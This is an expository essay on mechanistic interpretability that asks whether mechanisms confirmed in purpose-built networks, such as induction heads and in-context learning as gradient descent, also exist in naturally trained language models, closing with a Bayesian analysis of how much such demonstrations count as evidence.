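# Do mechanisms confirmed on purpose-built networks also exist in naturally trained language models?

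## Purpose-built networks and naturally trained language models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation inside a trained neural network produces its behaviour. This is hard to work out for large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they contain billions of adjustable numbers and nobody designed what each one does. Researchers therefore often test a theory on a purpose-built network. It may be very small, it may be trained on data they generated themselves, or it may be a large model they retrained to behave in some odd way. The theory often passes, but whether the same mechanism exists in a language model trained on ordinary text, with no theory in mind, is a separate and usually harder question.

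### What a language model computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of what comes next. In between, each token position carries a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step for position *i* at layer *l* as

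$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here *h* is the vector, *a* is what the layer's attention heads add, and *f* is what its feed-forward part adds. An attention head brings information from earlier positions into the current one, in proportions it computes from the contents of those positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers can only pick up what earlier ones put there. That makes it the natural place to look for a mechanism.

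Pretraining sets the model's adjustable numbers, called weights. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This repeats across hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The procedure doesn't specify how the model should make its predictions, so training may produce a particular routine that lowers the prediction error, or a different one that works equally well.

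Copying from earlier text is one routine that helps language models predict the next token. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular pretraining corpus, appear earlier in their context of roughly 4,000 tokens.

### Induction heads and what a mechanistic claim asserts

A mechanistic claim is a statement that a network produces a behaviour by a particular internal computation or representation. The best-known example concerns induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers built without feed-forward layers.

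Suppose a model is given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", an example from Rai and colleagues, and splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The right continuation is "urs", which two attention heads in different layers produce together. The first head adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "urs" also records that "D" came before it. The second head, working at the final "D", attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "urs". This takes more than one layer because the first head must write the record before the second can use it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, unlike a memorised table of common phrases.

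A theory of a specific mechanism predicts a signature, a measurable pattern that should appear if the mechanism is present. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their signature. The test gives the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. To count as an induction head, an attention head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that following token more likely. Because the tokens are random, remembered phrases can't help the model predict the repetition.

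The claim that one particular network contains an induction head is weaker than the claim that ordinary training produces induction heads in a stated population of language models. Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to improve its predictions using material in the prompt, without any change to its weights. They analysed 34 transformers and rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

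Whether evidence about a network is causal or correlational depends on the tool used to gather it. Probes give correlational evidence. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to read a variable from a network's activations (the internal numbers it computes on a given input). For example, researchers could fit a linear classifier to residual-stream vectors from French and English sentences, then measure how often it identifies the language of new sentences correctly. A high score would show that the vectors contain information about the language, but not that the network uses it.

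An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, made to test whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Typically, the researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is", replaces one component's activation with its activation from the same sentence about Italy, and measures how much probability shifts from "Paris" to "Rome". A cruder intervention, called ablation, removes a component's contribution altogether. Rai and colleagues point out that the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. A drop in performance may then result from later layers receiving unfamiliar input, which would make it weak evidence about the component.

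Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a variable in advance. It rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set, and measures how strongly each latent is active on each token. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent is most active and guess what it represents.

### Built for which claim, and how much

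A purpose-built network is one whose weights, data or objective someone chose in order to produce a predicted mechanism or behaviour. Whether a network counts as purpose-built always depends on the claim being tested. For example, a pretrained model might be trained further until it asserts false facts about baking cakes. That model is purpose-built if the claim is about how models store false beliefs, but it is close to an ordinary model if the claim is about induction heads, since nobody set out to change how it copies.

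A network isn't purpose-built just because it is small. Elhage's team simplified their two-layer transformers to make them easier to interpret, and discovered induction heads in them. Those networks are doubtful evidence about large models because they are so different, not because the team built in the result.

Purpose-building is also a matter of degree. The table runs from the most arranged case to the least.

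| Grade | What the experimenter fixes | What is left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights written by hand | The whole mechanism | Nothing |
| Training on the very task the mechanism solves | The task, the scoring, usually a tiny architecture | The weights, and so which solution appears |
| Training from scratch on synthetic data | A data source with the structure the theory assumes | Whether, where and in what form the network represents that structure |
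| Training on natural-looking text with a planted variable | One hidden variable and how it changes | Whether the network tracks that variable alongside everything else in the text |
| Pretrained model fine-tuned to show a behaviour | The behaviour and the examples that teach it | How the network produces the behaviour internally |
| Unmodified model | Nothing with the claim in view | Everything the claim is about |

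*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without training. One of the compiled programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, each with a known meaning. Such networks are useful for checking interpretability tools because the right answer is known. They don't show what training would find, and even a little training can change how they work. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix, while freezing every other weight and penalizing departures from the original at any layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The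 original used one slot per target position, and the compressed network seems to have replaced these slots with a single number.

*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 "semi-synthetic" transformers. Gradient descent sets their weights, but the training method pushes them to follow a known circuit.

Induction heads also appear in networks trained on the task itself. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention-only layers and one head per layer. Its input was a synthetic list of item-label pairs followed by a query item, and only the answer to the query counted towards the loss. The network learned an induction head, which finds the query's earlier occurrence and returns the label after it. For a simpler version that starts with all weights at zero, they proved that training stays within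 a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, however large the model. In experiments, only three of those dimensions ended up mattering, and together they make up an induction head. No one has an account this exact for a large language model. The synthetic task requires only the induction rule, whereas predicting ordinary text also requires grammar, facts and style, so copying has to share the network with all of them.

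Jerpelea (2026) tried to restore that competition in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. He had an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations at every token along one of eight directions. The active direction was the planted variable, and it changed at random, always to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a new model of 110 million parameters on the text alone. Each token gave only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the planted variable (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Jerpelea also trained two control models, one on text with no steering and the other on text steered along the same eight directions but with jumps to any of them, which removed the ring. Comparing the three models separates the effects of the planted ring from those that such text would have produced anyway.

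Researchers call most fine-tuned cases "model organisms". *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models trained to show an undesired or unnatural behaviour, usually as a stand-in for one that might arise by itself. Researchers commonly make them by further training a finished chat model on transcripts that display the behaviour, or on invented documents that describe it. The paper's examples include a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military topics.

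This grade shows that the order in the table is rough. A fine-tuned model sits near the unmodified end because almost everything inside it comes from ordinary training, but the experimenter has installed the behaviour under study more directly than Jerpelea installed his variable. Intent also matters, because a behaviour that appears as a side effect of a plausible change to training is better evidence about ordinary training than one installed deliberately. The forum post *Three types of model organism* calls organisms "constructed" when researchers optimise them directly for the property they want to study, and "natural" when researchers make a plausible change to a training pipeline and observe what follows.

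### A hard case: nobody trained for the geometry

The hardest test of the definition comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer only to predict the next token. The tokens came from a hidden Markov model with three states, a source that moves at random between states an observer cannot see and emits a token at each move. According to their theory, a good predictor must track a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, updated with each token. For this source, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression on the network's 64-dimensional residual stream recovered the fractal. The pattern sharpened during training and collapsed when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, so it was not simply an artifact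 of the regression.

There is a fair case that this network is not purpose-built. It was trained on the standard language-modeling objective, and no term in the loss involved geometry. The result also deserves credit because the prediction could have failed, whereas a hand-written network is certain to contain what its author wrote.

But the data came from the model of the world that the theory assumes. The language had only three tokens and three hidden states, and the network had nothing else to learn. Jerpelea himself objects that showing transformers can model belief states on such a language does not show that they will on a natural one. The network is therefore purpose-built, through its data, when it is used as evidence that models trained on ordinary text track belief states. It is not purpose-built for the narrower claim that transformers trained on small hidden Markov models do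 so, since it is one of those transformers.

So the label cannot be settled without specifying the population. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes this as a sampling problem. Each trained network is one instance, with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, and researchers have no clear principles for deciding which other networks it represents.

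### From the built network to the unmodified one

Induction heads are a favourable case because researchers have traced them to unmodified models. Trott suggests that they were likely to be there because the mechanism operates directly on token sequences, and training rewards predicting upcoming tokens. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored the attention heads of 12 pretrained models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on repeated random tokens. They found heads with the induction pattern, mostly in the early-middle layers.

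The importance of induction heads carried over less well. Yin and Steinhardt ablated attention heads and measured accuracy on tasks where the prompt gives ten worked examples and then a new case. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, as long as the "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, were left intact. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating induction heads and ablating function vector heads had similar effects.

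The conflict with Olsson's team is partly about measurement. They compared how easy the 500th and 50th tokens of a text are to predict, and by that measure induction heads still matter more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows as models get larger. There is also more than one kind of copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses interventions in Llama-2-7b, an unmodified model, to separate heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words spanning several tokens.

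Tests on larger models showed that two-layer toy models were right about the existence of induction heads but a poor guide to how much they contribute to model behavior. Rai and colleagues note that many findings about features and circuits come only from toy or small models, and that if those findings do not transfer, researchers will have to interpret each large model more or less from scratch. When a theory has succeeded only on a network built for it, it is unclear how much that success should raise confidence that ordinary training produces the same mechanism.

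## Showing that a mechanism is possible and showing that it occurs: in-context learning as gradient descent

When a paper reports that transformers implement some mechanism, it may be supporting any of four claims. They need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Some setting of the weights implements the mechanism | A construction or a proof |
| Some training procedure finds such weights | A trained network whose internals match the construction |
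| Ordinary pretraining finds them | A test on an unmodified model |
| Most language models have them | Tests on a sample of unmodified models from a stated population |

Each claim in the table after the first needs evidence beyond what supports the one above it. Training may never reach weights that someone can write by hand. Even if training on one synthetic task reaches them, training on ordinary text may not, and one pretrained model may not be typical of others. People usually want to know whether the general claim in the last row is true.

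The theory that language models learn from examples in a prompt by simulating gradient descent is a good case to study, because much of the dispute about it depends on whether the claim is that this mechanism is possible or that it occurs.

### A gradient step written into attention weights

In-context learning leaves the network's weights fixed. According to the theory, the network's layers instead use gradient descent to train a small implicit model, such as a linear regression, on the examples in the prompt, then use that model to answer the query. The implicit model's parameters exist only in the activations.

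For linear regression, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down attention weights that do exactly this. The problem is to find a matrix *W* for which *Wx* is close to *y* on *N* examples. The loss, and the change that one gradient step with learning rate *η* makes to *W*, are

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2,\qquad \Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

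The step changes the prediction for a new input *x* by *ΔWx*. Apart from the factor in front, this is a sum over the examples, where each term is the example's current error multiplied by the dot product of its input with *x*.

An attention head computes a sum of the same shape. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the head adds up the values in proportion to the scores. A last matrix, *P*, maps the total back into the residual stream. Standard attention first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left softmax out, and they packed each example's input and label into a single token. Their weights are

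$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$$

Here *I* is an identity matrix and *W*₀ is the implicit model's initial weight matrix. The key and query matrices keep a token's input and erase its label, so the score between an example and the query token is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix computes the example's error, *W*₀*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ.

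Take the rule *y* = 2*x*, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query at *x* = 3, *W*₀ = 0 and *η* = 0.2.

| | Gradient descent | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each example | Error × input: −2 × 1 = −2 and −4 × 2 = −8 | Value × score: −2 × 3 = −6 and −4 × 6 = −24 |
| Sum, scaled by *η*/*N* = 0.1 | −1, so *W* rises from 0 to 1 | −3, so the query token goes from (3, 0) to (3, −3) |
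| Prediction at *x* = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3, after a change of sign |

The same layer also changes the example tokens to (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the second number is the part of each label that *W* = 1 doesn't explain. A second copy of the layer then adds −1.5 to the query token. This makes the prediction 4.5, the same as a second gradient step would give by raising *W* to 1.5. The match is exact if only the examples, and not the query token, supply keys and values. Further layers bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 6.

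This proves that some weights implement the mechanism. Their existence isn't very surprising, since attention multiplies inputs together and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent on a linear regression needs exactly such products.

A construction also gives no reason to favour gradient descent over other algorithms. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that a standard transformer, including its softmax, can take a gradient step on one example with a fixed number of layers and a hidden size proportional to the number of input dimensions, *d*. It also proves that a transformer whose hidden size grows with *d*² can perform an update of ridge regression, which solves for the best weights directly instead of approaching them in steps. Since transformers can do either,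 only experiments can show which one a trained transformer does.

### Networks trained only on regression

Both groups then trained transformers to see what they would learn. Akyürek and colleagues chose the transformer's weights *θ* to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{f,\,x_1,\dots,x_n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i),\,T_\theta([x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i])\big)\right]$$

For each sequence, they drew a random linear function *f*, gave the transformer some inputs with their correct outputs, and penalised its error on the next input. Von Oswald and colleagues used nearly the same objective but scored only the final query. Because every sequence is a new regression problem, the network can do well only by inferring the function from the examples. These networks are therefore purpose-built for the claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent, even though the objective doesn't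 require gradient descent.

In the simplest case, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer, mostly on problems with ten examples and ten input dimensions. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were nearly identical to those of one well-tuned gradient step. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, they found that the trained weights also matched the hand-written ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss. The trained layer also got worse in the same way as gradient descent when inputs came from a wider range than in training. A proof by Ahn and colleagues, described in *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), offers a theoretical explanation. It shows that, with the best weights, such a layer performs one gradient step, using a learned matrix to adapt the step to the distribution of inputs.

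Trained networks match gradient descent less closely as they become more like real language models. With several layers, they outperform plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could still describe them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer network, however, they had to tune two parameters per layer, and a fit with ten adjustable parameters is weaker evidence than a fit with one. A simple average of the trained and constructed weights also no longer worked. Adding softmax and layer normalisation, both standard in language models, made the alignment worse. The team also put inputs and labels in separate tokens, as a text prompt more nearly does. A two-layer network then seemed to use its first layer to merge each pair, so it matched one gradient step rather than two, and it took about ten times as long to train.

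Akyürek and colleagues trained full transformers, with softmax and feed-forward layers, on eight-dimensional problems. One-layer networks were closer to a single gradient step than to the other algorithms tested, though the match was not close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to ordinary least squares, which solves directly for the weights with the smallest squared error. When the team added noise to the labels, the best match was the version of ridge regression that is statistically optimal for that amount of noise.

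They also probed a trained network for two quantities that these algorithms compute. The probes could recover the sum of input-label products from around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector from around layer 12. Probes for the first quantity did much worse on a control network that had nothing to learn from the prompt because its function never changed. But nonlinear probes beat linear ones, whereas the construction in the proof stores these quantities linearly. The network therefore seems to compute roughly the right quantities, but differently from the construction.

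So whether training even finds gradient descent depends on the network. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) cites another rival explanation from Fu and colleagues (2024), who found that trained transformers behave more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and converges much faster than gradient descent.

### The test on LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that none of this shows what ordinary pretraining produces. They distinguished two hypotheses. The universal hypothesis (Hypothesis 1) is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any weights that self-supervised pretraining produces and for any well-defined task. The existence hypothesis (Hypothesis 2) is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make the two equivalent.

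The constructions and the regression experiments support the existence hypothesis. They offer little support for the universal one, because natural text doesn't consist of input-label pairs from a single family of problems. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

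One of Shen and colleagues' arguments concerns sparsity. LLaMA-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If inputs and labels each take that many, the hand-written key and query matrices each have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of their entries are zero. About 75% of the entries in the value matrix are zero. Shen and colleagues counted the near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B and found far fewer than the hand-written matrices would require.

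This argument from counting zeros rules out a literal copy of the hand-written matrices, but not other matrices that perform the same computation. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only two products of matrices need to match their construction: the key matrix with the query matrix, and *P* with the value matrix. Multiplying *W*_K by any invertible matrix and *W*_Q by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves every attention score unchanged, but can make both *W*_K and *W*_Q much denser. The products needn't be sparse either if a model stores inputs and labels along directions that don't line up with single coordinates.

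Their point about the scale factor *η*/*N* is harder to dismiss. The factor depends on the number of examples, which varies between prompts in real use but was mostly fixed at ten in the regression experiments. A language model would need some way to adjust for this variation, and the construction doesn't include one.

#### Order sensitivity

The argument from order concerns behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how a model stores anything. Batch gradient descent averages over its examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. If in-context learning were the same algorithm, the order of the examples in a prompt wouldn't affect the output either. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and the output probabilities varied substantially, which refutes an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent.

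Other versions of gradient descent depend on order. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) reply in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that applying the updates one example at a time removes the discrepancy, and the construction by Akyürek and colleagues does process examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues tested two such variants, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than either. However, they fine-tuned LLaMA's own weights rather than a small implicit model inside it. A real transformer also uses the position of each token, which could add order effects to a computation that otherwise resembles gradient descent. A version of the theory that relies on these effects would need to predict their size.

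#### Comparing the outputs

The main experiment used four classification datasets: AGNews (news topics), SST-2 (sentiment), and CB and RTE (whether one text follows from another). Shen and colleagues put one, two, four or eight worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes and then gave it the query alone. They also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle layer or one deep layer, guessing that an implicit model might be there.

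They compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on three metrics: accuracy, measured over the whole vocabulary; token overlap, the share of the ten most probable next tokens that two sets of outputs had in common; and a modified cosine similarity between the probabilities of those shared tokens. On the two similarity measures, fine-tuning matched in-context learning much less closely than in-context learning matched itself when the examples were reordered. Fine-tuning was also usually less accurate and needed far more data. Its accuracy was 42% on AGNews and 36% on RTE with eight examples, and 69% and 65% with 512.

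This is strong evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is not a hidden form of fine-tuning the whole model, but much weaker evidence against a few gradient steps on a small linear model held in the activations. Training seven billion weights to convergence on eight examples differs from that procedure, and it overfits. The restricted fine-tuning is more similar, and the value matrix was a reasonable guess because the hand-written construction stores *W*₀ there. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every subset of the weights, so they may have missed the right one.

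The universal hypothesis is also easy to refute, since one counterexample from one model on one task is enough. Shen and colleagues concede that it "may be too strong". Someone can think that many large models use something like gradient descent on some tasks without accepting the universal hypothesis. They would have to say which models and which tasks, though, and Shen and colleagues point out that those conditions are unclear.

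### Similarity scores that untrained models match

Some evidence from pretrained models also supported the theory. Dai and colleagues (2023) reported that worked examples in a prompt change a GPT-like model's activations in much the same direction as fine-tuning does. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and found problems with the metric and the baseline.

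The metric starts from *z*, the vector that an attention layer outputs when the prompt contains no examples. It measures how this vector changes when examples are present and how it changes after fine-tuning, then takes the cosine similarity of the two changes. Dai's team rescaled all the vectors to length one before subtracting, and this inflates the score. Suppose the two changes, *r* and *r′*, are random, unrelated to each other and to *z*, and √3 times as long as *z*. Adding either one to *z* gives a vector twice as long as *z*. After rescaling, the measured changes point along *r* − *z* and *r′* − *z*, and their similarity is

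$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|}=\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot2\|z\|}=\frac14$$

Unrelated changes should score zero. The real model, averaged over six datasets, scored only 0.187 with the rescaling and 0.102 without it.

The missing baseline was a null control, a case where the mechanism should be absent. Deutch and colleagues used a transformer with random weights, which can't learn in context. Its attention outputs were as similar to fine-tuning as the trained model's, with both averaging about 0.09 over five datasets. On a corrected measure of changes in attention patterns, the trained model averaged 0.22 against 0.15 and scored higher on three of the five datasets. The evidence for the correspondence is therefore slightly stronger than the paper's headline result suggests, but still weak.

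They also gave a structural reason to doubt that the correspondence could be exact. In a forward pass, a layer's response to the examples can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on gradients that come back from later layers. They devised a variant of fine-tuning that updates each layer using only that layer's own provisional prediction. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention patterns, but remained low in both cases.

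This objection doesn't apply to the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, where each step uses only quantities that earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues explain that "gradient descent" means different things in the two lines of work. Dai's team meant gradients with respect to the transformer itself, while the regression studies mean gradients with respect to a simple function inside it.

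### An identity that holds for every such network

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that may seem to settle the matter for all transformers. They showed that a transformer block with a context gives the same output as the block without the context, if its feed-forward weights change in the right way. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention output for the query alone, *A*(*C*, *x*) the output with context *C*, and *W* the first matrix of the feed-forward part. In the simplest version, the required change is

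$$\Delta W=\frac{W\,[A(C,x)-A(x)]\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^{2}}$$

Multiplying *W* + *ΔW* by *A*(*x*) confirms this, because the denominator cancels and leaves *W A*(*C*, *x*), which is what the block computes when the context is present.

This is an identity, not an empirical finding. It holds whenever *A*(*x*) isn't zero, for any prompt, with or without examples, and for any weights, including random ones. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. Models satisfy it whether or not they can learn in context, so confirming it in a pretrained model would provide no evidence about what pretraining produced.

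The step from weight changes to gradient descent is just as general. Adding context tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, and any sequence of changes *G*ᵢ can be written as gradient descent on the loss −trace(*G*ᵢᵀ*W*)/*h* with learning rate *h*. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark, but argue that the interesting part is the form of the gradient, which measures how much each new token alters the attention output. They also state that the model never computes *ΔW*. Even for a fixed context, *ΔW* differs from query to query, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all queries.

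Some of their experiments test more than the algebraic identity. In one, they compared the implicit weight changes with those from fine-tuning on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, which the identity doesn't guarantee. But they trained these transformers on linear regression, so the result is about what that kind of training produces.

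Such algebra shows that a certain gradient step would give the same output, but it can't show that pretraining gave the model a learning algorithm, though it is easily mistaken for confirmation of this. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the identity to a block modelled on Gemma, a family of open-weight language models, and proves it by substitution. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) rewrites softmax attention as one gradient step on a reference model and describes this as "confirming the ICL–GD equivalence".

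### Pretrained models since 2025

More recently, Narnoli and Surdeanu compared pretrained models with other learning algorithms on six text-classification datasets. They gave the same examples to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat, logistic regression as a stand-in for gradient descent, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the most common label among similar examples. With ten examples, all five systems scored 88% or 89% on AG News. On SST-2, the language models scored 90% to 93% and the classifiers 72% or 73%. When the examples were relevant to the query, the language models mostly gave the same answers as the classifiers, and agreed slightly more often with nearest neighbours. Agreement fell when the examples were less relevant, perhaps because the models were relying on knowledge from pretraining.

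The small advantage for nearest neighbours is weak evidence about the mechanism. Both classifiers used text representations from a separate model, so this logistic regression isn't the gradient descent that a language model might perform on its own representations. The gap on SST-2 doesn't count against the theory either, because gradient descent on better representations could also score above 90%.

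Psycholinguistics offers a more discriminating test. People who have just read "the girl gave the boy a ball" are more likely to use that construction, especially when it is unusual for its verb, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that this is what we should see if a learner updates in proportion to its error, because a surprising example causes a larger update. If reading a construction simply leaves it active for a while, surprise should make no difference. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports the inverse frequency effect in unmodified language models. Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose work Narnoli and Surdeanu summarise, also found it and inferred that in-context learning is error-driven.

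The effect could have been absent, so finding it in pretrained models supports error-driven learning in general, though not gradient descent specifically. A Bayesian learner, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives, would also typically shift further after a surprising example. But the Bayesian account has problems too. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings by Falck and colleagues that language models violate a consistency condition that Bayesian predictions must satisfy.

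*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. The claim that in-context learning is exactly equivalent to fine-tuning by gradient descent has failed tests on pretrained models. The weaker claim, that these models contain an implicit model that improves from layer to layer, remains largely untested. A direct test would locate the implicit model's parameters in the activations, change them, and check whether the predictions shift as the theory requires. None of the tests described here does that. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations provide stronger causal evidence for function vector heads.

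## Why a network built to show a mechanism is weaker evidence

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns, as Rai and colleagues did, that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large networks. The main weakness comes from choosing a network so that the mechanism will appear in it, rather than from the difference in size. If von Oswald's team had trained a network as large as LLaMA-7B on nothing but regression problems, its success would still have been weak evidence about what LLaMA-7B learned from ordinary text.

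### The argument from likelihood

The argument starts from what philosophers call the law of likelihood. As *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* states it, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first. The usual measure of how strongly the evidence favours it is the likelihood ratio, one probability divided by the other. A wet street favours rain over a dry night, but it hardly favours rain over street cleaning, because either would wet the street.

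A researcher who wants to demonstrate a mechanism picks a task that the mechanism solves, removes most of what else the network might have to learn, and often simplifies the architecture. If the researcher chooses well, the network will probably learn the mechanism. But those choices have nothing to do with ordinary training. The demonstration is therefore nearly as likely to succeed if ordinary training doesn't produce the mechanism in a given population of language models as if it does, so its success is hardly evidence either way.

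For example, von Oswald's single linear attention layer matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. That regression experiment would have come out the same even if LLaMA-7B learns from its prompt in a quite different way. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B itself, so their result depends on what the model learned in pretraining and bears on ordinary models, whatever the comparison's other faults.

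Both kinds of network are transformers trained by gradient descent. If no transformer could learn the mechanism, it would be missing from both the regression network and LLaMA-7B. Building a network that learns the mechanism therefore rules out one way G could be false, and how much this supports G can be calculated.

### How far success can raise the general claim

Let L be the claim that some training makes transformers learn the mechanism. G entails L, because ordinary training is one kind of training. Suppose also that a successful build, S, bears on G only through L. In other words, someone who already knew that L was true would learn nothing more about G from the success. Writing P(G | S) for the probability of G given S, and ¬L for "L is false", Bayes' theorem gives

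$$P(G\mid S)=\frac{P(G)\,P(S\mid L)}{P(L)\,P(S\mid L)+P(\neg L)\,P(S\mid\neg L)}\;\le\;\frac{P(G)}{P(L)}$$

The second term in the denominator covers cases where the researchers report success even though L is false, perhaps because their measurement was faulty. Dropping this term can only make the fraction larger, and *P*(*S* | *L*) then cancels, which leaves the bound on the right. If reported successes are always real, the bound is exact.

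If P(G) = 0.15 and P(L) = 0.6, a successful build raises the probability of G to 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. Out of 100 theories as plausible as this one, 60 would describe a mechanism that transformers can learn (L), and 15 of those 60 would describe one that ordinary training produces (G). A successful build can't raise the probability further because it shows only that the theory is one of the 60, not whether it is one of the 15.

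G is false for 85 of the 100 theories, and a build would still succeed for 45 of those 85. Success therefore has a probability of 1 if G is true and about 0.53 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If researchers then test an unmodified model, they might get a result that is seven times as probable if G is true as if it is false. The odds on G were 1 to 3 after the successful build, so this result would raise them to 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70. Without the build, the same result would have raised the probability of G from 0.15 to 0.55.

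Once L is certain, a second success with a purpose-built network adds no evidence, but a test on another unmodified model can raise the odds again.

How much a build can add depends on how doubtful L was beforehand. In the table, G always starts at 0.15. Conditions are so favourable that the build would succeed 99 times in 100 if L were true, but it would never succeed if L were false.

| P(L) before the build | P(G) after success | P(G) after success and a test with ratio 7 | P(G) after failure |
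|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.025 |

In the last row, nearly everyone already expected that some transformer could learn the mechanism, so success raises the probability of G by less than one percentage point. A build like this is most informative when it fails, which its designers try to prevent, because failure would nearly refute G.

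A failure is this damaging only if the task required the mechanism, the network was large enough and training went on for long enough. If one build in five would fail even when L is true, a failure in the last row lowers G only to 0.125. Some mechanisms may also need the variety of natural text to develop, so a small network trained on one synthetic task could fail to learn a mechanism that large models have.

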